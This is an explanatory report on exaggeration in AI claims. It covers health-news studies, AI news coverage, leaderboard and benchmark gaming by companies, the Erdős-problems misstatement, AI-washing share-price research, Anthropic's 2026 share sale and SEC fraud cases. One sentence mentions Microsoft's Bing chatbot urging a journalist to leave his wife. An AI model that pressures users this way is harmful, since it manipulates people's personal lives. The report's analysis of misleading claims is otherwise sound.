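Most people learn about AI from news stories, and reporters often start from a company's or university's announcement. Exaggeration can enter in the research paper, the announcement or the news story. Researchers have measured this most carefully in health news, where they can compare all three.

### Exaggeration in health news

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories about them. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper, causal claims based on correlations, and claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations.

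Coders graded the strength of each text's wording. On their seven-step scale for causal claims, saying that wine "might increase" cancer risk ranks above saying that the two are associated and below saying that wine increases the risk. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's. Coders therefore didn't need to know whether wine increases cancer risk, but they couldn't detect exaggeration in the paper itself.

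| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the press release did | Stories that exaggerated when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

For causal claims, 81% of news stories exaggerated after an exaggerated press release, compared with 18% after an accurate one, so exaggeration was 4.5 times as likely. The ratio of the odds is larger, about 20, because odds divide the chance that a story exaggerates by the chance that it doesn't (81 to 19 against 18 to 82).

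Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggeration in news was still linked to exaggeration in press releases for causal claims (odds ratio 24) and claims about people (odds ratio 27), but not for advice, perhaps because advice is hard to code. For example, a press release that warns against eating too much chocolate counts as exaggerated if the paper didn't include that warning.

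Hype often starts with scientists themselves. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues found "spin" in the abstracts of 17 of 41 medical trials in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012). In 16 of those 17 cases, the spin carried through to the press release and the news. When the abstract had no spin, only 3 of 24 press releases added any.

The evidence that exaggeration gets more coverage is less clear. Sumner's team and Bratton's each compared exaggerated and accurate press releases in three ways. In all six comparisons, the exaggerated ones made the news more often, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the comparisons overlap, but a small benefit is possible. Bratton's team also cites a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which the exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely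 to make the news.

All of this evidence is correlational, and some research may be easy to exaggerate at every stage. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent them 312 press releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a neutral synonym change. The press offices could reject any of the suggested changes.

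Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when Adams and colleagues had suggested better wording for the press release, and in 52% when they hadn't. This small effect was statistically significant, but the effects on the stories' main claims and on caveats were not. The gap was much larger when they compared press releases by final wording instead of by randomly assigned group. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-worded press release and 32% after a badly worded one, but this comparison is again correlational.

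The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because many press offices were already writing cautiously. Among press releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious in the groups that got wording suggestions and 70% in the others. Even if press release wording caused the whole 28-point gap in news headlines, this 6-point difference would change fewer than two news headlines in a hundred. Caution did not visibly reduce coverage, since 55% of press releases made the news with or without the suggested wording.

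Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstated causal claims fell from 28% of press releases in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after Sumner's paper appeared. Publicity about the problem may have contributed to the fall, but the comparable figure for 2011 was 19%, so the 2014 figure may just have been unusually high.

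None of these studies covered AI, but when an AI story is exaggerated, the company's announcement is probably still worth checking before blaming the reporter.

The numbers are less likely to apply to AI companies. Universities' press releases usually accompany a peer-reviewed paper, whereas an AI company often writes the technical report, the announcement and the comparison chart itself, and billions of dollars may depend on the response. But a reporter can test a new chatbot the same afternoon, unlike the findings of a cancer study, so false claims about current products should be easier to catch.

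### How newspapers cover AI

Early research suggested that companies dominated the news about AI. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets, in which nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. These figures measure industry's prominence in the coverage, and a company's announcement can still be accurate.

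Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found more cautious coverage in the United States. They coded 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. More articles stressed benefits than costs (46% to 37%), but few used the language of hype, such as comparing AI to the discovery of fire. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype.

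The tone depended heavily on whom the reporter quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The subject of the story may explain part of this gap, because a reporter covering a product launch will call the developer and one covering surveillance will call a campaigner. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

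A cautious tone doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and some said people should lower their expectations. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the study period ended. The reporters may well have described the AI of early 2022 correctly, but their disappointment did not predict well how AI would develop.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) describes a full-blown hype around chatbots, drawing on the websites of six chatbot makers, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI greeted users with "Ask me anything", although ChatGPT often made up its answers. Reporters then wrote about chatbots' unsettling behaviour, including a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing urged a *Times* journalist to leave his wife. The *Times* also covered the competition between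 companies as an arms race, and in 2023 open letters warned of human extinction.

Bareis blames reporters as well as companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the *Times* that the word "race" sometimes worried him, so in this case the newspaper was adding drama that he didn't want.

Bareis explains well how these stories reinforced one another but can't show how common they were. A search for "chatbot" alone returned 723 articles, but Bareis hand-picked the final 86 and gives no count of sceptical ones. The study also treats warnings of extinction as part of the hype without examining the reasons for them. It overstates the case against AI in one place by claiming that ChatGPT at first contained no information at all. A model that had learned no facts could not have answered so many factual questions correctly.

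*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers most of the same period on a much larger scale, and its findings are closer to Vicsek's view. Piper and Pearman used two language models to extract the morals of 8,924 English-language stories about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American stories were more often about risk, greed and scepticism. About 33% of North American stories had a negative tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions.

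But North American news tends to be negative about other subjects too. Piper and Pearman also sampled 4,000 articles that had turned up in their search but weren't mainly about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than among the articles about AI. Adjusting for tone cut North America's lead in the share of articles with a cautionary moral from 15 percentage points to 5. That adjustment may be too large, since real concern about AI would make both the tone and the moral more negative.

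North American news stories about AI were most negative when they involved politics, and generally more positive when they covered semiconductors or finance. Someone who mainly reads business news may therefore get a more favorable impression of AI than someone who follows politics.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on AI coverage in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper between 2020 and 2023. They reject the idea that journalists systematically hyped AI, but found that reporters often presented it as inevitable. Magalhães thinks this still served the interests of big technology companies. His view is reasonable, because investors who believe AI is inevitable have less reason to check any one company's claims.

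These studies disagree partly because they cover different periods and measure different things. Vicsek's team counted frames and sources in coverage from before ChatGPT, whereas Bareis interpreted selected stories from after it. More importantly, tone is a poor measure of hype, since both positive and negative stories can be true or false. Unlike Sumner's team, these researchers did not compare each claim with the evidence behind it, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of AI news exaggerates.

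### Publishing the best of many scores

Test scores are easier to check. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

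P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

A company that tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the top score inflates its result, because each score depends partly on luck in who votes and what they ask.

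Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to a model ranking. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A gap of this size is normal when scores have error ranges of about 20 points either way, so luck alone can move a model several places. Those error ranges imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of 27 random draws is typically about two standard deviations above average, so Meta could have gained about 20 points by testing 27 identical models and keeping the best score.

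The actual benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

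LMArena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone, which shrinks as votes accumulate. But LMArena was defending its own site, and several of its critics worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on it.

LMArena also said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the site had room for. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes should correct a score that was high by luck. LMArena argued that if the versions really differ, it is good to help a company find its best one. That argument is fair as long as the company then releases that version.

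Meta's launch post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), credited a score of 1,417 on LMArena to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena complained, in a statement that Willison reposted, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Neowin reported that the ordinary version later ranked below rivals that were months old.

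In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But Meta used the score to advertise a different model from the one tested. To realise this, a reader would have had to notice the word "experimental" and guess what it meant.

Developers can also train models on Arena votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that a machine judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters.

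### Comparisons, charts and demonstrations

A company can also make its model look better by choosing a favorable comparison. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini had used 32 sampled answers per question, while GPT-4 had used a simpler method. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both used the simpler method, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both used Google's. Google's technical report gave all four scores, but the company advertised the pair that gave Gemini its largest lead.

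OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a benchmark score. OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. OpenAI said in a note that it had used only the 477 tasks it had validated on its own computers. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, it would have scored 71.5%.

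Anthropic had reported two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same test that May. The model scored 72.7% normally and 80.2% when it made several attempts and a scoring model picked one. Customers could use the second method themselves at a higher cost, which was not true of Meta's private tests. The 80.2% is therefore a fair claim, although comparing it with a rival's single-attempt score would be unfair.

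Charts can exaggerate the difference between accurate numbers. If two models score 80% and 82% and the axis starts at 79%, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI showed a chart in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and it looks like an error rather than hype, since the bars were labeled with the correct numbers and OpenAI's website had a correct chart.

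Demonstrations are harder to check because viewers can't see the failed attempts. In a video for Gemini's 2023 launch, the model seemed to talk aloud about a duck while someone was drawing it. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. The video was inaccurate, even though within a year and a half both OpenAI and Google released assistants that could talk about live video.

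### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which ones are still open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, announced that he and a colleague had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

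GPT-5 had found ten existing proofs in published papers that Bloom had missed, but most readers would take Weil's post to mean that it had produced new ones. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

As in the health studies, the wording got stronger as the claim moved away from the research. "Listed as open" became "previously unsolved", and a useful literature search became a mathematical breakthrough. OpenAI had the information to avoid this, because days earlier its researcher Sébastien Bubeck had praised GPT-5 for discovering that one of the ten problems had been solved 20 years before. Weil may have misunderstood, but his claim was still hype because it went beyond the evidence.

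A search for old proofs doesn't test whether a model can write a new one, so the embarrassment was hardly evidence of whether AI was close to solving such problems itself. There was already better evidence from July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours instead of years, so these results didn't prove that original research was close, but they were a reason not to rule it out.

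Seven months after Weil's post, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found grids that do somewhat better, but conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. That is, for any fixed exponent c above 1, such as 1.01, the maximum is less than n^c once n is large enough. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed c above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^c such pairs.

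This time OpenAI had a new proof, which nine outside mathematicians verified in May. It was one of many results that AI produced in mathematics in 2026. Weil's post was still false, because GPT-5 hadn't solved those ten problems. Anyone who remembered the post had good reason to wait for the mathematicians to check the new proof, but no reason to doubt the result after they had.

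## What share prices and disclosures show

Studies of news coverage can show that a claim was exaggerated, but not that anyone paid more because of it. Share prices are better evidence of this because listed companies speak to investors on known dates and traders react within minutes. Economists have used these prices to test whether a company's shares rise when it talks about AI, and whether the rise lasts if the company does little with AI afterwards.

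### How an event study works

Researchers usually measure how an announcement affects share prices with an event study. They predict how much a share's price would have changed without the announcement, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual change to get the abnormal return. If a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, and one day it rises 5% while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3.8%. Researchers add up these returns over the days around the announcement, average the totals over many companies so that unrelated news cancels out, and attribute the result to the announcements.

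The method is much more reliable over days than over months. An error of 0.02 percentage points a day in the predicted return adds up to 0.06 points over three days but 3.6 points over 180 days. If the error is larger for companies that talk about AI, it can be mistaken for investors' reaction to that talk.

### Companies that added ".com"

The best-known precedent comes from the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that when companies switched to internet-related names, their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar however much business the company did online, so investors seem to have paid for the association alone.

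Investors gave some weight to substance. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com*, found that shares rose more when a company combined a name change with other strategic moves than when it changed only its name.

Cooper and colleagues found no later fall and described the gain as permanent. But the name changes took place in 1998 and 1999, when internet shares were still rising, and a premium can look permanent if researchers stop measuring before the boom ends. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper, Rau and three others found that after the crash, companies gained about 64% over 60 days by dropping their internet names.

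### AI talk and AI hiring in the United States

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) looked for a similar effect in AI. AI washing means claiming to use AI when you don't, or claiming that your AI is better than it is. The sample has 721 listed US companies outside the technology sector, all of which had discussed AI at least once, and covers 2016 to mid-2024.

Li measured companies' talk about AI using managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results to investors. Software found the 100 terms most closely associated with "AI" in each year's calls, and ChatGPT then picked out the passages about AI work the company was currently doing in-house. To measure action, Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of each company's jobs that involved AI.

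Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with its own past, an increase in talk did not predict an increase in AI staff over the next two years. It did before 2019, so talk seems to have become a less reliable sign of action as AI became more fashionable.

Talk about AI raised share prices slightly. Companies whose talk was one standard deviation higher (a large but not extreme difference) gained an extra 0.25% in the three days around their results. Employing more AI staff did not raise share prices immediately. After 360 days, extra talk was associated with a gain of about 1.4% for companies that employed any AI staff in the year after the call, and a loss of about 1.2% for those that employed none.

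A gain of 0.25% is worth $2.5 million to the shareholders of a $1 billion company, but the company gets money only if it sells shares. Li's later conference poster, also called *AI Washing*, has the most direct evidence on this. On calls in the week before a sale of new shares, companies talked about AI much more without employing more AI staff, and investors' reward for this talk was about seven times the usual. The poster puts the usual reward at 0.2%, so the reward before a sale would be about 1.4%, or roughly $1.4 million extra for a company selling $100 million of shares.

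That is a modest sum, and some of the talk may have been sincere. Companies often sell shares because they plan to expand, and a company planning to expand into AI would talk about it before the sale and hire after it.

Managers also have a personal reason to talk about AI. Li found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose executives had the least at stake. Their AI staff did not clearly increase. However, such executives tend to run large companies, and ChatGPT may have mattered more to large companies. Li adjusted for company size but not for that possibility.

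### The same pattern in China

In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied about 2,300 Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial and software companies. They scored each company's talk about AI by how often AI terms appeared in its reports and investor presentations. They raised the score if an image-reading AI model judged that the pictures did not support the text, such as generic internet images beside ambitious claims.

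Their measure of action combined the quality of a company's patents, its investment in software and other intangible assets, and the share of its pay that went to research staff. They labelled a company as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% for its industry and its action over the following year was below the median. About 12% of their observations met both conditions.

The table compares the two studies. Each figure is the abnormal return that went with one standard deviation more talk.

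| | Li, United States | Wen and Guo, China |
|---|---|---|
| Around the results | +0.25% (3 days) | +1.3% (7 days) |
| Later, companies labelled as washing | −1.2% (360 days) | −7.1% (180 days) |
| Later, other companies | +1.4% (360 days) | +0.3% (180 days, not significant) |

In China, the companies labelled as washing did not get a significantly larger premium at first. As with the imaginary start-ups Alder and Birch, investors initially paid about the same for claims with or without substance.

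Wen and Guo also found signs that the need for money encourages exaggeration. Among companies that had trouble raising finance, those that talked more about AI later invested less. The companies they labelled as AI washing had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, which suggests that they tend to follow fashions.

The later falls are less certain than the early gains. Li's main long-run result, the gap of about 2.6 points between the two groups after 360 days, is statistically significant only after adjusting for factors such as company size, age and profitability. Without those adjustments, the gap is 0.75 points and could easily be due to chance. After 180 days, the period Wen and Guo used, Li found no significant gap either way.

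The studies also differ on timing. Wen and Guo conclude that the fall comes six to twelve months after disclosure, although their table covers only the first 180 days. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that also uses earnings calls, reports overvaluation for three quarters and a reversal over the next seven. The studies agree that the premium eventually disappears, but the timing would probably be more regular if a single, well-understood process were causing it.

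### More talk, and more use

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality* reports that the number of sentences mentioning AI on companies' earnings calls rose more than fivefold after the release of ChatGPT.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) measured how much of the extra talk about AI describes AI that companies already use. It covers about 33,000 regulatory filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point in those years. A passage counted as describing use only if it named an AI technology and its application, and stated that the company had already deployed it.

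| Passages per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| Passages describing AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Share describing AI in use | 25.8% | 13.5% | |

Companies' reports of actually using AI tripled, but made up a much smaller share of what companies wrote about AI. The total amount they wrote about AI grew by a multiple almost twice as large, so it overstates the growth in reported use, though some of the additional writing did report real use.

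The share of passages about planned AI use barely changed, going from 7% to 6%, and most of the growth was in general or unclear statements. Some of those statements warned investors about the risks of AI rather than promoting it. Karasan did not study share prices or check whether companies used AI as they said, so the paper can't show that vague statements about AI raised money.

The year-by-year figures make it harder to identify pretenders. In 2023, passages about AI rose by about 60%, while passages describing its use did not rise. Reports of use then nearly tripled in 2024 and rose by more than 50% in 2025. Someone judging companies at the end of 2023 would have seen only the increase in talk. These figures are totals for all companies, so the ones that talked about AI in 2023 may not be the ones that later reported using it, but some probably are.

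### Other explanations for the reversal

Researchers who look for AI washing can therefore mistake early adopters for pretenders. Li gave companies a year to employ AI staff, so one that took 18 months would count as a pretender. Li's poster uses a stricter test, counting only companies that hire no AI staff for two years after talking about AI. This excludes most slow starters and still finds 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022. Li also left out talk about AI bought from other companies, since OpenAI's customers, for example, may not need their own AI specialists.

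Software can also misread the text. Karasan compared a language model's classifications with 1,000 passages annotated by hand. About 81% of the passages the model labelled as real use were correct, but it missed almost half of the real examples. The model was small, and Li and Wen and Guo used different ones, so their error rates may be lower. A classifier that misses real use will still make companies seem to use AI less than they do.

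*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) checked a related set of labels against the Chinese regulator's records. About one in eight cases labelled as AI-washing had no matching violation. The regulator may have missed some of these, but others were probably wrongly labelled.

Li's measure of action, the share of AI jobs, is specific to AI and predicted later AI patents, whereas talk did not. The Chinese index is much weaker because it counts patents and research pay of any kind. A company that patents a new alloy would score well on it, while one that uses AI throughout its warehouses might score badly. The large later fall in China could therefore partly reflect poor returns at companies that do little research of any sort.

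A general fall in technology shares could also be mistaken for a punishment for hype. Li guards against this fairly well by leaving out technology companies and comparing each company with others in the same industry and quarter. If all retailers fall together, the comparison is unaffected. The comparison would still mislead if traders sold AI-themed shares within an industry regardless of how much each company had done with AI. Wen and Guo adjusted for industry and quarter separately, so a slump that hit one industry in one quarter could still affect their result.

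Neither design solves the problem of hindsight. Suppose a manufacturer sincerely plans to build an AI team and announces it, but loses its largest customer three months later, cancels the hiring, and sees its shares fall. Li would label the announcement as washing because of what happened afterwards, and the fall would look like investors punishing empty talk. A better test would judge each claim on the evidence available when it was made, and only then look at the share price.

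The same data suggest that investors may also have undervalued companies that built up AI skills quietly. AI hiring did not move share prices at first, but it was associated with large gains later, of about 25% after 360 days in Li's 2025 paper and 9.3% after twelve months on the later poster. Part of the gain may reflect successful companies hiring more people, and the drop between the two versions is a reason not to rely on either number. Some companies have reason to understate their AI investment so that competitors don't learn about it, a practice that *Caught up in the AI rat race* calls "AI hushing."

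There is fairly good evidence that companies get a small, immediate rise in share price when they talk about AI, but weaker evidence that investors later reverse it for companies whose claims are hollow. The rise is tiny compared with the 74% that companies gained by adopting an internet name, although changing a name is a much bigger event than adding a few sentences to a call.

### Anthropic's share sale

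None of these results apply directly to the companies that build the leading AI models. Li and Wen and Guo excluded technology companies to study businesses that borrow AI's reputation. Anthropic, for example, doesn't need to hint at a connection to AI to attract attention, and its AI products earn billions of dollars.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the best public evidence so far of what investors will pay for an AI company. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and raised $81.3 billion. The price was above Anthropic's proposed range and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale set a record only for initial proceeds. SpaceX initially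 raised $75 billion in June, but its total reached $85.7 billion after its banks took up extra shares.

Trading began on 19 November. The shares rose as much as 34% when the market opened, then closed at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was 17% above the offer price. Stan says worries about AI helped push the main US share indexes to seven-month lows the same day.

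A 17% first-day rise is ordinary for a new offering. Companies usually set the price somewhat low to make sure the shares sell, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has tracked US offerings for decades, puts the average first-day gain since 1980 at just under 20%. In 1999, at the height of the internet boom, the average was about 70%. The 17% gain went to the investors who had bought at $83. Anthropic would have raised almost $14 billion more if it had sold the same shares at the closing price.

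An event study can't show how much of the $81.3 billion came from hype. Anthropic's shares had never traded publicly, so there was no normal return to subtract. The prospectus that described a $40 trillion pool of wages also showed revenue growing more than thirteenfold in a year, so nobody can observe what investors would have paid after reading only about the revenue.

Sam Altman offered an explanation that week, telling Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That may well be true, but OpenAI plans to sell its own shares in 2027, and Altman benefits if investors believe AI shares are scarce.

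### High prices and doubtful investors

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify. They write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of those cash flows and B is the bubble. P is observable, but F depends on assumptions about growth and risk, so any estimate of B depends on them too. A $1.5 trillion price for a five-year-old company, which many people would call a bubble, is therefore not enough by itself to show that there is one.

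Suppose that in ten years Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and investors value it at 20 times that profit. Investors who buy shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation would then need the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion to have earned 10% a year, which requires yearly revenue of about $650 billion. A return of 15% a year would require about $1 trillion of revenue. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow from its current rate of $68 billion by roughly 25% a year for the lower return or 31% for the higher one. Both rates are far below its recent growth, but very few companies of that size have sustained either for a decade. People who accept all the published figures can therefore still disagree about whether the price is a bubble.

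Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They think prices are best supported among suppliers of computing equipment. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres. They are more worried about start-ups with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects and highly valued private AI laboratories.

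This division is useful, but its parts are less independent than it suggests. Some of Nvidia's customers pay with money they raised from investors, so its sales would also suffer if AI laboratories could no longer raise money. Nvidia's revenue is good evidence that companies are building data centres, but only indirect evidence that people will pay enough to use them.

Professional investors have become more doubtful about AI spending. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, a record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting in AI. The net figure is the percentage who said companies were investing too much minus the percentage who said too little. It could come from 45% against 7%, so it does not necessarily mean that a majority thought companies were overinvesting.

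The survey question is also about spending rather than honesty. Suppose four companies each describe their products accurately and each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market. Together they have built enough to serve 160% of it, so some will lose money even though none exaggerated. Conversely, a company can exaggerate without causing a bubble if investors discount what it says.

Fund managers can also be wrong as a group, and doubt doesn't always stop them from buying. Anthropic's record share sale took place in the same month as the survey. Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that after an industry's shares had risen sharply, a crash became more likely but average returns did not necessarily fall. An investor could therefore see a serious risk of a crash in AI shares and still have a reason to own them.

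## What companies say when false claims carry legal liability

Courts and regulators can demand a company's internal records, so they can sometimes find out whether managers believed what they told investors, which share prices cannot show. Managers who expect such demands have a reason to choose their words carefully. It is therefore worth comparing what an AI company says when it could be sued with what it says elsewhere.

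### What the law forbids

US securities law forbids anyone selling shares from making a false or misleading statement about a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. A true statement can also be misleading if it leaves out such a fact. For example, a start-up could mislead investors by truthfully saying that its AI agent settled 1,000 insurance claims last month, but not that staff corrected 900 of them by hand.

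How much an accuser has to prove about the speaker's state of mind depends on the rule.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they must prove about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, on any purchase or sale of shares | Investors and the SEC | Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2), on offering and selling shares | The SEC | Carelessness |
| Section 11, on prospectuses filed with the SEC | People who bought the shares | Nothing, if they sue the company itself |

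Section 11 makes a prospectus the legally riskiest place to exaggerate. If a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus caused its shares to fall from the $83 offer price to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for the 980 million shares sold. They could do so even if the statement was an honest mistake.

Courts don't hold companies liable for puffery, which is praise too vague to treat as a statement of fact, such as calling a product "revolutionary". Opinions get some protection too, but in a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a prospectus can mislead in two main ways. The speaker may not hold it, or may leave out facts showing that it lacks the basis investors would assume. A chief executive who writes "we believe our agent is ready for hospitals" without mentioning that it failed its only hospital trial could be liable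 for the omission.

Forecasts get the most protection. Under a 1995 law, investors can't successfully sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and gives specific warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A manager who has no evidence for a forecast, but doesn't know it is wrong, is therefore fairly safe.

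Congress excluded initial public offerings from that law, along with companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC. Forecasts in a first prospectus have weaker protections. An older SEC rule protects those made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, and judges tend to excuse those accompanied by specific warnings. Anthropic's forecasts therefore faced stricter rules in its prospectus than they will on its future earnings calls.

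### Claims about AI that did not exist

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told the public that its AI could spot companies and trends before they "make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these statements false and misleading, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

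Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI completed online purchases "without human intervention". He claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud, alleging that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contract workers in a Philippine call centre, and later in Romania, were placing the orders by hand.

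Nate closely resembles the imaginary start-up Birch, which could pass an investor's trial only by secretly hiring people to do the work. Saniger allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them, and restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation. When the workers could not keep up, he allegedly had his team build the kind of simple bots he had mocked competitors for using.

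Saniger assured one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine". A court might well have dismissed that claim on its own as puffery, but a success rate of 93% can be checked against the company's records.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, so these remain allegations. Both cases were at an early stage in June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel wrote about them. The criminal case had pretrial motions due in September and a court conference set for 5 November. It is the first AI-disclosure case to move towards a trial instead of a settlement, so it will be the first in which a defendant seriously tests the government's arguments.

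Kubient, an advertising company, publicly claimed that its AI detected about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had not analysed any real data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges in a parallel case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

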